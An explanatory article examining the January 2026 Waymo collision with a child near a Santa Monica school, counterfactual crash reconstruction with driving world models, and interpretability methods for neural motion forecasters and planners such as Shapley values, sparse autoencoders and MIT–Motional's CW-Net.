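On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no safety driver hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) places the collision within two blocks of the school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo's reports prompted the NHTSA document, so it is not fully independent. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that police said the child had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. The police reported no injuries, but Waymo later told NHTSA of minor ones.

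Waymo wrote in a blog post on 28 January that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A car moving at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph.

Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) introduces a method for estimating how quickly an attentive driver would respond when a crash is imminent. Slides by Victor (2021) define the modelled driver as unimpaired, with eyes always on the conflict. This driver is harder to match than an average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone. When Waymo replayed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, the modelled driver prevented 62% of them and Waymo's system prevented 75%, according to The Robot Report.

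If the car and the human driver brake equally hard, at 7 m/s², the gap between 6 and 14 mph corresponds to the car starting to brake about 0.3 seconds sooner. The comparison therefore shows that the car reacted faster after the child appeared than a very good human would have, which matters for deciding whether its reactions were at fault.

The comparison presumably gives the modelled driver the same approach speed as the car, which leaves out the decision to travel at 17 mph there. A car that braked in the same way from the same spot, but approached at just under 16 mph, would have stopped before reaching the child ($\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9$). Waymo's speeds are rounded and the child was moving, so the exact threshold means little. But if about 1 mph of approach speed could matter this much, the choice of speed needs explaining at least as much as the reaction time. Many human drivers,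 though not all, would have slowed to a crawl beside double-parked cars at a school.

A forecaster produces modes only for people it has detected, so it would have had none for a child hidden behind an SUV. Waymo's comparison would come out the same whether or not the planner had allowed for somebody running out, so it is a justification of the car's behaviour.

Exponent made a similar comparison for Cruise. It allowed a human driver 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and more than a second to brake, and concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit the woman too. But it also found that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. The comparison was favorable to Cruise for the collision but not for the dragging, so the result depends a good deal on which moment a company chooses to compare.

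NHTSA's inquiry starts earlier in the events than Waymo's comparison. On 28 January, the agency opened a preliminary evaluation, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles, to examine whether the car was appropriately cautious near a school at drop-off time. It will also examine how the system is meant to behave in school zones, including whether it obeys speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. The opening document contains questions but no findings. A preliminary evaluation is the first stage of a defect investigation, after which NHTSA either closes the case or moves to an engineering analysis that can lead to a recall. School Transportation News' *Investigation Into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision With Student* reports that the agency was already investigating Waymo after one of its cars passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta.

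### Replaying a crash with a different action

Whether a slower car would have missed the child is a counterfactual question about one real event. Investigators in Tempe faced a similar question about whether the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own system was driving, would have prevented the crash. Volvo simulated the crash with that braking switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle because the video did not show them exactly. In 17, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a steady walk in a straight line, and Volvo was testing its own product, so the results probably somewhat overstate how well the braking would have worked.

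Newer methods try to generate the video that a car's camera would have recorded. They use driving world models, which are neural networks that produce future footage from past footage and a chosen path for the car. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, show that the usual way of doing this answers the wrong question. Let $H$ be the recording up to the moment when the car's action changes, $a'$ the alternative action, $F^+$ the rest of the real recording, and $Y$ the video that follows. The usual method generates video from

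$$p(Y \mid H, a'),$$

while the question about the real event concerns

$$p(Y_{a'} \mid H, F^+).$$

The first expression leaves out $F^+$, which contains what actually happened next. If an investigator gave a world model the Santa Monica footage up to the moment before the child appeared, and asked it to show the car moving more slowly, the model could reasonably generate a street where no child runs out. The slower car would avoid the collision only because the child was missing from the generated scene.

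Zhang and colleagues measured the problem in a simulator, where they could rerun the same traffic with a different action and see the true outcome. Each of their 186 cases included an event such as a car emerging from a side street. They scored each generated video from 0 (matching a run in which the event never happened) to 1 (matching the true outcome). When they used one image-comparison network to judge the match, two existing world models scored 0.38 and 0.31 overall. They then projected the recorded scene into the camera's new position and let the model fill in only what the recording did not show, which raised the scores to 0.70 and 0.67.

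In one check, they substituted footage from a different case with a similar event. The score on the main measure hardly fell, from 0.66 to 0.62 for one model and from 0.67 to 0.64 for the other, though a separate measure of visual difference did expose the swap. The small drop should worry a court, because it means a high score on the main measure shows that the video contains such an event, but not that it is the event that took place.

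The method covers about one second after the action changes, and everyone else moves exactly as before. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a pedestrian who would have stopped for a slowing car would keep walking in the reconstruction. The method could also miss a pedestrian who would have started to cross because the car slowed. The researchers had only ten pedestrian cases, too few to report separately. They say that judging liability would require a reconstruction in which other road users react.

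Another weakness is that the world model invents areas the camera never saw, including part of the space behind the Santa Monica SUV. Even a perfect video would not show what the car's forecaster would have predicted. To find that out, someone has to run the original version of the driving software on the altered scene, and usually only the manufacturer has that version.

### Where the facts came from

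| Crash | From logs and recordings | From engineers' analysis | Not recovered, or not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Labels, predicted paths, speeds and the one-second suppression of braking | The link between new labels and lost history; the likely effect of Volvo's emergency braking | What made the labels alternate; how the woman reached the central strip from which she crossed |
| San Francisco | Speeds, the moment of contact, the second movement and the wheel-speed mismatch | Why the software recorded a side impact; the part played by the map; the estimates for a human driver | How fast the Nissan threw the woman; which video the DMV saw; most details of the forecaster |
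| Santa Monica | Speeds before braking and at contact, as Waymo reports them | The 14 mph estimate for a modelled driver | Whether the planner allowed for a hidden child; the inputs to the estimate |

Some of the information in the last column is permanently lost, such as the speed at which the Nissan threw the woman. Other entries probably still exist in company files, including the details of Cruise's forecaster that are blacked out in the public version. Recorder rules affect how much of this material a company must store, and an injured person may be able to see it only through disclosure in a lawsuit.

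## Why is a neural motion forecast hard to explain, and what can tests on a trained model show?

Suppose an investigator obtains a motion forecaster exactly as it ran at the time of a crash. It consists of millions of numbers, none labelled with a meaning such as "about to cross". But the investigator can change its inputs, or the numbers it computes along the way, and run it again. In the shared scene, such experiments might show why the forecaster gave the pedestrian at the kerb a 0.30 probability of crossing.

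### Why a forecast is harder to explain than a label

Researchers developed most attribution methods for classifiers, according to *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation* (2022). A classifier that labels a photo "cat" has one obvious output to explain, its score for "cat". A forecaster outputs several paths with probabilities, so someone has to choose which number to explain. It could be the probability that a pedestrian crosses, their predicted position after 4 seconds or the forecast's error, and each can have a different explanation. For example, the map might determine the predicted path of a crossing pedestrian, while their recent speed determines the predicted probability that they cross.

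People also respond to one another. The pedestrian might be more likely to step out because someone else is already crossing, and that person might have set off because a van stopped for them. A forecaster could pick up a pattern from any of these movements. Even people disagree about which road users affect a car's driving. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five people mark them, and 24% of the road users on the combined list were marked by only one of the five.

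Readings taken close together in time also contain much of the same information. A pedestrian's position barely changes in a tenth of a second, and two positions are enough to calculate their speed. If an engineer deletes a single reading, the network can often compensate using the readings on either side, so the forecast hardly changes. Deleting the readings one at a time could therefore make the whole track look irrelevant.

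Deleting a lot at once causes the opposite problem. A busy junction with every parked car removed is unlike the recordings the network learned from, so the forecast may change because the scene is unfamiliar rather than because the parked cars mattered. An engineer must also decide how to represent a removed object. A blank track might be meaningless to the network, and a track of zeros could describe a person standing still at the centre of the map.

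The last difficulty is that several causes may each be enough to produce the same behavior. Roelofs and colleagues point out that if two pedestrians are blocking a car's path, removing one of them doesn't change what the car does. Someone who tested the model by removing one person at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

### Dividing up the 0.30

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with some of these problems. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a payout fairly among players who had earned it together. For a forecaster, the players are the inputs and the payout is whichever number needs explaining. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

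$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr),$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any subset that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when the forecaster receives only the inputs in $S$. The bracket on the right is the change in output from adding $i$. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which the inputs in $S$ come first and $i$ comes next. A Shapley value is therefore the average change from adding an input, over every order in which an engineer could add them.

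An example with two inputs and invented numbers is enough to show how this works. Suppose a second person is already crossing in the shared scene, and an engineer runs the forecaster four times.

| What the forecaster receives | Probability of "crosses" |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 0.10 |
| The pedestrian's own motion | 0.20 |
| The other person crossing | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.30 |

The pedestrian's own motion adds 0.10 if it comes first (from 0.10 to 0.20) and 0.16 if it comes second (from 0.14 to 0.30), which averages 0.13. The other person adds 0.04 if they come first and 0.10 if they come second, which averages 0.07. The two averages add up to 0.20, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.30. They don't explain the starting 0.10, which comes from the map and everything else the engineer left in place.

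The Shapley values don't show how much of the rise depends on both inputs being present. Alone, the pedestrian's motion adds 0.10 and the other person adds 0.04. The remaining 0.06 appears only when both are present, and the formula splits it evenly between them. The values are also a poor guide to why the car braked. In the first section's cost comparison, the planner brakes only if the probability of "crosses" is above about 0.24. That probability would be 0.20 without the other person and 0.14 without the pedestrian's motion, so the car would have held its speed in either case. The other person was therefore as necessary for the braking as the pedestrian's own motion, despite having about half its Shapley value.

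Shapley values work better than removing inputs one at a time when several causes are each enough. If either of two inputs alone raised the probability to 0.30, removing them one at a time would suggest that neither mattered, while the Shapley formula would give each a contribution of 0.10. Shapley values still rely on unrealistic scenes, because most of the model runs use scenes with something missing. They also require a lot of computation. A scene with 24 other road users has nearly 17 million possible subsets, so researchers usually average over a random sample of the orders in which road users can be added.

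### Do forecasters use other people's movements?

The first of these tests gave results that look contradictory. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, computed Shapley values for several forecasters, including Trajectron++ and PECNet, whose designers had said they modelled interactions between people. The researchers removed a neighbour by cutting the neighbour's link to the target person in the network's representation of the scene, and removed the target's own past by replacing it with that of someone standing still.

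On three standard collections of pedestrian and traffic recordings, nearly all the accuracy came from the target's own past motion. Even the most useful neighbour in each scene contributed almost nothing, about as much as a random person inserted from elsewhere. Trajectron++'s average error on the nuScenes driving data was 0.49 with or without neighbours. On recordings of professional basketball, removing the neighbours raised the error from 4.86 to 6.62. The design could learn from interactions, but did so only where they mattered enough in the training data.

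Makansi and colleagues divided the forecaster's accuracy, rather than its output, among its inputs. Measuring accuracy requires knowing what the person did next. An investigator has that information after a crash, but a car does not have it at the moment it brakes. A score near zero for a neighbour means only that including the neighbour did not improve the forecasts on average, though it may still have changed many of them.

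Roelofs and colleagues found such changes in newer forecasters. Five labellers watched 20-second recordings from Waymo's dataset and marked every road user who might have influenced the recording car. On average, only 13% of road users got a mark from even one labeller. The researchers then deleted all the others and reran the forecasters, which were predicting the recording car's own path. Ideally, these deletions would not have changed the forecasts.

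Instead, the error changed by an average of 25% to 38% (0.07 to 0.23 m), depending on the forecaster. Error here means the average distance between the true path and the closest predicted one. Most forecasts barely changed, but some errors changed by more than 1 m and a few by as much as 8 m. In one example, the forecaster stopped predicting the right turn that the car went on to make.

This effect barely shows in the overall average, because deleting irrelevant road users improved the forecast in 43% of scenes. The average error of the forecaster MultiPath++ rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 m, while the average change in either direction was 0.141 m. The two studies are therefore compatible, since neighbours can change many forecasts without improving them much overall.

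Roelofs and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The forecasters may have memorised coincidences, such as the number of cars in a distant car park, or may have seen too few nearly empty streets in training. They may also have used other road users to infer where the road was, even though they had a map. After some deletions, the predicted paths broke the rules of the road.

### Newer forecasters

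Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, computed Shapley values for five forecasters published between 2022 and 2024, and repeated the deletion test on two of them, MTR and EDA. They used the Shapley values to sort the other road users in each scene into those who improved the forecast and those who made it worse. They then measured the error, in metres, with all of them present, with only the helpful ones, and with none.

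| Forecaster and data | Everyone | Only helpful road users | Nobody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet, nuScenes | 1.05 | 0.96 | 1.12 |
| LAformer, nuScenes | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| MTR, Waymo | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| EDA, Waymo | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| BeTop (predicts two road users jointly), Waymo | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.22 |

Jost and colleagues conclude that helpful and harmful influences nearly cancel out. This fairly describes the nuScenes rows, where including other road users reduces the error by only 6% or 7%. It doesn't fit the Waymo rows, where the reduction is about a fifth and, for MTR and EDA, leaving out the harmful road users barely helps. The results in the middle column are also somewhat too favorable, because the researchers chose the helpful road users after seeing the true path. Choosing with hindsight would improve the results of any forecaster whose errors are partly random.

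The researchers' most worrying result came from training QEANet five times on the same data with only the random starting point changed. The five copies were almost equally accurate, but agreed on which road users were helpful about as often as chance would predict. Repeating the calculation on any one copy gave consistent results, so the disagreement came from differences between the copies, not a fault in the measurement. A company that retrains its forecaster could therefore keep the same accuracy while changing what the forecasts depend on, and an explanation obtained from the current software may be wrong for the version that was running at the time of a crash.

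The deletion results are more encouraging, because the newer forecasters seem to depend more on relevant road users. Deleting irrelevant road users changed the error by 13% for MTR and 17% for EDA, while deleting relevant ones changed it by 62% and 73%. In the 2022 tests, the two kinds of deletion had almost the same effect, averaging 0.131 and 0.145 m, though the comparison is rough because the training differed. Jost and colleagues also added a filter that limits how much information about other road users reaches the rest of the network. It cut MTR's sensitivity to irrelevant road users slightly, from 12.7% to 11.6%, but separately trained copies still disagreed about which road users were helpful.

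### Attention weights

Many forecasters contain a component called attention, which seems to provide an explanation at no extra cost. It combines information about the surrounding road users as a weighted sum,

$$h = \sum_j \alpha_j u_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},$$

where $u_j$ is a list of numbers describing road user $j$, $s_j$ is a relevance score that the network computes, and $\alpha_j$ is the resulting weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1. An engineer can draw them over the street as lines of different thickness, and the picture is easy to read as "the car was watching this pedestrian".

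However, a large weight does not always mean a large effect. Suppose the network gives a parked van a weight of 0.8 and the other pedestrian a weight of 0.2. Before weighting, the van's numbers would add 0.1 to the score for "crosses" and the pedestrian's would add 2.0. After weighting, they add 0.08 and 0.40. The picture would show a thick line to the van, although the pedestrian contributed five times as much.

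There are other reasons to doubt that attention weights explain a forecast. Because the weights must add up to 1, some road user gets a large one even when nobody nearby matters. In a network with several layers, the later layers receive inputs that already mix information from many road users. Information can also bypass attention, as the target's own track does in the graph-based forecaster of Carrasco Limeros and colleagues. Jost and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Jain and Wallace, *Attention is not Explanation*, which found that attention weights often do not match other measures of importance.

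Attention can still help researchers choose what to test. On nuScenes data, Carrasco Limeros and colleagues found that their forecaster focused strongly on pedestrians and vehicles that stood along the edge of the road and took little part in the traffic. It received only the centre lines of lanes, so they suspect that it used these bystanders to locate the road's edge. Roelofs and colleagues suggested something similar about other forecasters. A display that highlighted a pedestrian at the kerb could easily mislead a passenger into thinking the car predicted that the pedestrian would step out, when the network might be using the pedestrian to locate the road's edge.

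### Searching the graph and editing the scene

GNNExplainer is a post hoc method for networks that, like this one, represent a scene as a graph of road users and lanes joined by links. It looks for the smallest part of the graph that still produces the same forecast. To do this, it gives every link a strength between 0 and 1 and adjusts the strengths to minimise, in simplified form,

$$d(\hat{y}, y_M) + \lambda \sum_e M_e,$$

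where $\hat{y}$ is the original predicted path, $y_M$ is the path predicted with link strengths $M$, $d$ is the distance between the two paths, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method favours small explanations. Links that keep a high strength are the explanation.

This can explain each mode separately, unlike an attention picture. At one T-junction, the forecaster's most likely path for a car was a right turn, and the most important links for that path were to pedestrians on the crossing. For the less likely path straight ahead, links to nearby cars became more important. A driver would probably find both explanations sensible, but they may still not be faithful to how the forecaster made its predictions.

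Masking is a cruder method that needs no optimisation. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues hid increasing proportions of the lanes or of the other road users, as if the car's sensors had missed them. The error over five predicted paths was 1.27 m with everything visible. It rose to 2.72 m without lanes, but only to 1.38 m without other road users. This forecaster depended mainly on the road layout, which fits the earlier finding that including nearby road users improves accuracy little on nuScenes.

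Average errors don't show whether a forecaster responds sensibly to a particular danger, so the researchers also edited individual scenes. In one, they removed the vehicle in front of a car and rerouted a bicycle across the car's path. The car slowed sharply in eight of the ten predicted paths and turned right in the other two. When they placed a stopped vehicle in front of another car, most of the predicted paths turned right to avoid it, but two unlikely ones left the road. Edits like these directly test how the forecaster responds to a specific change, but they cover only the changes that somebody thought to try, and a rerouted bicycle may move in ways that no cyclist would.

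*Interpretable Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles via Counterfactual Responsibility* (2023) uses counterfactual reasoning to describe the people in the forecast. It defines responsibility as how much a road user takes the welfare of others into account, and estimates it by considering how things might have gone otherwise. It groups these estimates into levels and builds them into an existing forecaster. In a simulation study on nuScenes data, the forecasts remained accurate. A predicted path could then come with a note that the driver had shown little regard for others. This note describes the driver's behaviour, so it explains the forecast only if changing the responsibility level would change the predicted path, which an engineer could test.

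### Finding features inside the network

All these tests use only the network's inputs and outputs. Engineers can also look at the numbers it computes in between, but each number is nearly useless on its own because it is usually part of many unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate those patterns.

In 2025, Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues, in *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?*, applied one to a reduced version of Wayformer, a well-known forecaster from Waymo and Google researchers. Wayformer first condenses the whole scene into a list of numbers, $x$, and then generates paths from it. The autoencoder converts $x$ into a list four times as long and back again:

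$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x)\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z.$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are tables of weights that training adjusts until the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. TopK keeps the 128 largest of the 49,152 entries in $z$ and sets the rest to zero. Because the autoencoder has to rebuild the scene from so few entries, each entry, or feature, tends to specialise in one pattern.

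To name a feature, the researchers collected the scenes that activated it most strongly and looked for something they had in common. Feature 7828 seemed to represent a slight right turn along a lane, and feature 21952 a crowded street. Feature 23899 responded to a single recorded situation, so the forecaster may have memorised it. Some features had no clear meaning, and checking all of the roughly 27,000 active features by hand would be very slow.

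The scenes that most strongly activated feature 6958 all showed left turns. When the researchers raised its value in randomly chosen scenes, the predicted paths swung left, whatever the street looked like. This is much better evidence of what the feature does than the similarity among the scenes that activate it. It shows that the feature can cause a predicted left turn, but not that the forecaster normally uses it to predict one, because an artificially high value may put the network into a state that no real street would produce. Lowering the feature's value in scenes where a car is about to turn left would test this more directly.

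The autoencoder also changes the forecast it is meant to explain. Replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ moved the most likely path by 26 cm on average. That is small compared with the forecaster's typical error of 135 cm, but it could move a pedestrian's predicted position from the kerb into the road.

In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) sorted recorded tracks into categories of speed, acceleration, direction and type of road user. They then trained linear probes, very simple classifiers, to identify these categories from a forecaster's internal numbers. On Waymo data, a probe identified the correct speed category 94.5% of the time. This is not surprising, since the forecaster receives speed as an input, and it doesn't show that the forecaster uses the information.

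To test that, Taş and Wagner compared the forecaster's internal numbers for fast and slow tracks and extracted the main direction in which they differed. Adding a multiple of this "control vector" while the forecaster was running changed its predicted speeds. After they refined the vector with a sparse autoencoder, a setting of −50 lowered the predicted speed by roughly 50%, and the relationship was nearly linear for changes of up to 50% in either direction. In another test, they halved the speeds in the true future paths, and setting the control vector to −50 reduced the error from 3.27 m to 1.17 m. They knew how much slower the paths were when they chose the setting, so the improvement is evidence that the vector can control predicted speed, but not that it explains the forecasts better.

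The vector that changes a pedestrian into a vehicle points in nearly the same direction as the one that increases speed. They were 11 degrees apart, and 8 degrees after refinement. Taş and Wagner expected a similarity, since vehicles are usually faster than pedestrians. But an engineer who used the "vehicle" vector to test whether the forecaster treats pedestrians differently from vehicles would mostly be testing how the forecast changes when pedestrians speed up.

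### Features in end-to-end planners

These methods may matter most for end-to-end systems, which may not produce a forecast that engineers can inspect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a planner that chooses a path from one camera image, the car's recent motion and a route instruction. The features fell into four groups, and those within each group tended to be active together. The most active group predicted with 98.3% accuracy whether the instruction was to go left, right or straight on.

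That figure is less impressive because the planner receives the instruction as an input. Gagvani and colleagues therefore varied the image, the instruction and the car's own motion separately to measure how much the features depended on the image. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its combinations with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The instruction and the car's own motion accounted for about two-thirds, although the exact split depends on which instructions and motions the researchers tried. Some features did respond to the street itself, for example when the researchers edited an image to change a traffic light or a stop sign.

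In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) tested whether such features were necessary. They studied planners that score many candidate paths on criteria such as avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. They replaced one feature at a time with its average value and measured how much each score changed. Suppressing features they had linked to mistakes improved collision avoidance and compliance with traffic lights, without any retraining. If removing a feature changes the decision, that is better evidence that the feature is a reason for the decision than a convincing name is.

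### Checking whether an explanation is faithful

Deletion tests apply the same idea to explanations based on inputs. An engineer ranks the inputs by their supposed importance, then removes them in that order. If the ranking is faithful, the forecast should change sharply at first and then hardly at all. An insertion test starts from an empty scene and adds the most important inputs first. When Jost and colleagues ran an insertion test on QEANet, the error fell as they added road users whose Shapley values indicated that they helped the forecast, and rose again as they added those whose values indicated that they harmed it.

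Carrasco Limeros and colleagues ran deletion tests on their attention weights and on GNNExplainer, and the results were poor by their own definitions. Removing the parts of the graph that each method marked as important changed the forecast in 57% of cases for attention and 47% for GNNExplainer. Keeping only those parts should have left the forecast unchanged, but it changed in 96% of cases for attention and 97% for GNNExplainer. The highlighted parts were therefore rarely enough to produce the forecast, even though the pictures looked reasonable.

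Those percentages may be too harsh. A classifier's label either changes or doesn't, but two predicted paths are almost never identical, so the result depends heavily on how close they must be to count as the same. Keeping only the important parts also leaves a very bare street, so the scene is again unrealistic. And deletion tests favour methods that work by deletion, including Shapley values.

An engineer can also check an explanation method without deleting anything, by replacing the trained network's weights with random numbers and producing the explanation again. This destroys everything the network learned, so if the new explanation looks much the same, the original cannot have been showing what the network learned. Jost and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and colleagues in which many methods for highlighting parts of images failed checks of this kind because they mostly traced the edges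 of objects. A method that always highlighted the nearest pedestrian would also fail, even though passengers might find it very convincing.

As a related check, Makansi and colleagues inserted random neighbours copied from other scenes, whose scores should be near zero. These neighbours scored much lower than the real ones on the basketball data but almost the same on the traffic data, so the researchers concluded that the forecasters made no real use of neighbours there.

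Comparing an explanation with human judgement measures its plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the network. Roshdi, Petzold and colleagues (2024), in *On the Road to Clarity*, compared heat maps from a network that predicts what a simulated pedestrian will see with records of where people looked. The score was 0.53, on a scale where zero means no better than chance. A higher score would make the heat maps more plausible, but a network can forecast well from things that people never look at, and a faithful heat map would then have to differ from the records of where people looked.

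Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because attention and GNNExplainer picked out similar links in the graph-based forecaster and both did badly in the deletion tests. Disagreement is more useful if the methods are answering the same question. Makansi and colleagues used Shapley values and found that a person's own past motion mattered most to a forecast. In *Scene-Aware Explainable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) also used Shapley values, but with a different forecaster and Waymo data. They ranked past motion last, behind the map, traffic signals and neighbours. They argue that past motion becomes redundant once the forecaster has the map, and that their ranking matches how people drive.

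Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because Shapley values divide credit equally between two interchangeable inputs, so the map's score should have fallen too. A map also doesn't show how fast anyone is moving. Part of the difference may come from how the scores were summarised. Liu and colleagues took the highest-scoring neighbour and signal in each scene but a plain average for the past, which raises the neighbour and signal scores relative to the score for the past. Their forecaster also received only one second of past movement. Running both calculations on one forecaster, with the same scenes and the same substitutes for missing inputs, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method rather than from driving itself.

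## Can a system be built so that its reasons are readable?

Post hoc methods try to recover reasons from a network that wasn't designed to make them readable. Some engineers instead build the system to compute its output from quantities people can read, such as "close to cyclist" or a number for how much a pedestrian prefers to keep walking straight. Researchers have tested most of these designs only on recordings or in simulation, but CW-Net has planned the path of a real car.

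### How CW-Net chooses a path

Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional developed CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), and their paper appeared in *Nature* on 2 September 2026. An earlier version, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), describes the design and the car tests.

The starting point was a working planner that receives the detected objects, the map and the route. A generator proposes several candidate paths, $\tau_1$ to $\tau_k$. One part of the network condenses the scene into a list of numbers, $h$, and an encoder, $E$, combines $h$ with each candidate. A final layer scores each candidate on how closely it resembles human driving, and the car follows the path with the highest score. The planner learned this scoring from 80 hours of expert driving. The score doesn't show whether a path ranked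 first because of a cyclist, a parked van or a quirk of the training data.

CW-Net replaces the final layer with two new ones. A concept classifier, $C$, gives each candidate path a value for every concept on a fixed list. A new scoring layer, $R'$, scores the path from those values alone. The car follows

$$\hat{\tau} = \tau_{\hat{\imath}}, \qquad \hat{\imath} = \arg\max_{i}\; R'\bigl(C(E(h, \tau_i))\bigr),$$

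which is the candidate whose concept values produce the highest score.

The classifier works on each path separately, so two paths through the same street can have different values for "close to pedestrian". Suppose that in the shared scene the planner has two candidate paths and two concepts, and the scoring layer multiplies "close to pedestrian" by −4 and "moving slowly" by −1. All the numbers here are invented.

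| Candidate path | "Close to pedestrian" | "Moving slowly" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 10 m/s | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.05 |
| Brake at 1 m/s² | 0.35 | 0.40 | −1.80 |

The system chooses braking because "close to pedestrian" would have been 50% on the other path. The dashboard in the car tests would not show this, because it displayed only the concept values of the chosen path, which here would be 35% and 40%. A full explanation of the choice has to compare at least two paths.

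Kenny and colleagues trained the two new layers together and left the rest of the network unchanged. The classifier learned from scenes with labels such as "approaching stopped vehicle". The scoring layer learned to copy the original planner by minimising

$$-\log \frac{e^{r'_{i^*}}}{\sum_j e^{r'_j}},$$

where $r'_j$ is the new score of path $j$ and $i^*$ is the path the original planner chose. Strictly speaking, CW-Net therefore explains a copy of the planner. This matters less than it would for a post hoc method, because the copy is what drives the car.

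The copy drives about as well as the original. On nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates recorded traffic and lets the car's actions affect what happens next, the two differed by less than 1% on every measure. The original was competitive with the best entries in the nuPlan challenge, though somewhat weak at starting from a standstill.

The concept classifier did much worse. In the 2024 version, its mean accuracy on data it had not seen in training was 54%. It found 77% of the cases in which a concept applied, but when it reported a concept, it was correct only 23% of the time. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* attributes the classifier's accuracy in a wide range of settings to the size of its training set, 130 million labelled scenes. That assessment seems generous, and The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous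 cars* notes that the supplementary results of the *Nature* version still show classification errors.

### Three tests with a safety driver

Kenny and colleagues then put CW-Net in a Motional car on a closed course and a private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. They identified three situations in which the driver misunderstood what the car was doing.

In the first test, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone, and the driver assumed the zone was why. The display showed "close to another vehicle" instead. The driver moved the car further from some parked cars and switched self-driving back on. The concept's value fell and the car drove off. This is decent evidence that the parked cars mattered, but moving the test car also changed its position relative to the zone. Moving the parked cars instead would have avoided this problem. The test also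 used a variant of CW-Net in which the concepts ran alongside the planner and did not determine the path, so it can't support the claim that CW-Net's concepts cause its decisions.

In the second situation, the car reliably stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But shortly before each stop, the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, although no vehicle was there. The researchers removed the cone, and the car still stopped in the same place. They then aligned the two runs' curves for speed and concept value in time and measured the distance between them. The distances were 1.12 and 1.6, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events, so the cone was not the cause. Holding the concept's value low and checking whether the planner still chose to stop would test the concept more directly.

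In the third test, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, yet "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. After noticing the low reading, the driver began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that this caution was justified. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and was choosing paths that would have hit them. A separate rule-based safety system had overruled the planner and stopped the car.

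The driver could not have learned all this from a reading below 1%. Because the classifier was so inaccurate, the reading might have meant only that the classifier had missed a cyclist the planner was avoiding. Even so, the reading gave the driver a reason to be careful that watching the car would not have provided.

### What the online studies measured

Because one safety driver is a small sample, Kenny and colleagues recreated the three situations online for 120 people. Some participants saw CW-Net's explanation, while others saw a generic one as a control. They all then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 with the generic one, a very large difference for a study of this kind (1.58 standard deviations).

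The result is less impressive than it looks, because someone who reads "close to another vehicle" will agree less strongly that the passenger zone stopped the car, whether or not the explanation is true. The study shows that people understood and believed the explanations, but not that they could predict what the car would do next.

The studies in the *Nature* version come closer to that. According to The Rundown, one involved nine Motional experts and 30 other people, and another analysed data from 99 participants, comparing concept explanations with information about speed and steering. People who saw the concepts predicted the car's behaviour better, including during surprising events. The second study used recordings of a person driving on public roads, so the concepts on the screen were not controlling the car that participants watched. Neither study shows that CW-Net would prevent crashes.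 Drivers also needed time to make sense of the percentages, partly because of the display's design.

### Are the explanations faithful?

In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), who works at Motional and helped develop CW-Net, writes of the system, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". The cyclist test is a counterexample, because the car braked without a concept triggering it. The claim holds for the path the planner chooses, but the car does not always follow that path, because the safety system can take over. A display of concepts would need a separate signal to show when this happens.

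A concept can cause a planner's decision and still be wrong about the road. "Approaching stopped vehicle" helped cause the stop beside the cone, so it was a faithful explanation of the planner. An engineer can use it to look for the fault, but a passenger who read it would look for a stopped vehicle that wasn't there.

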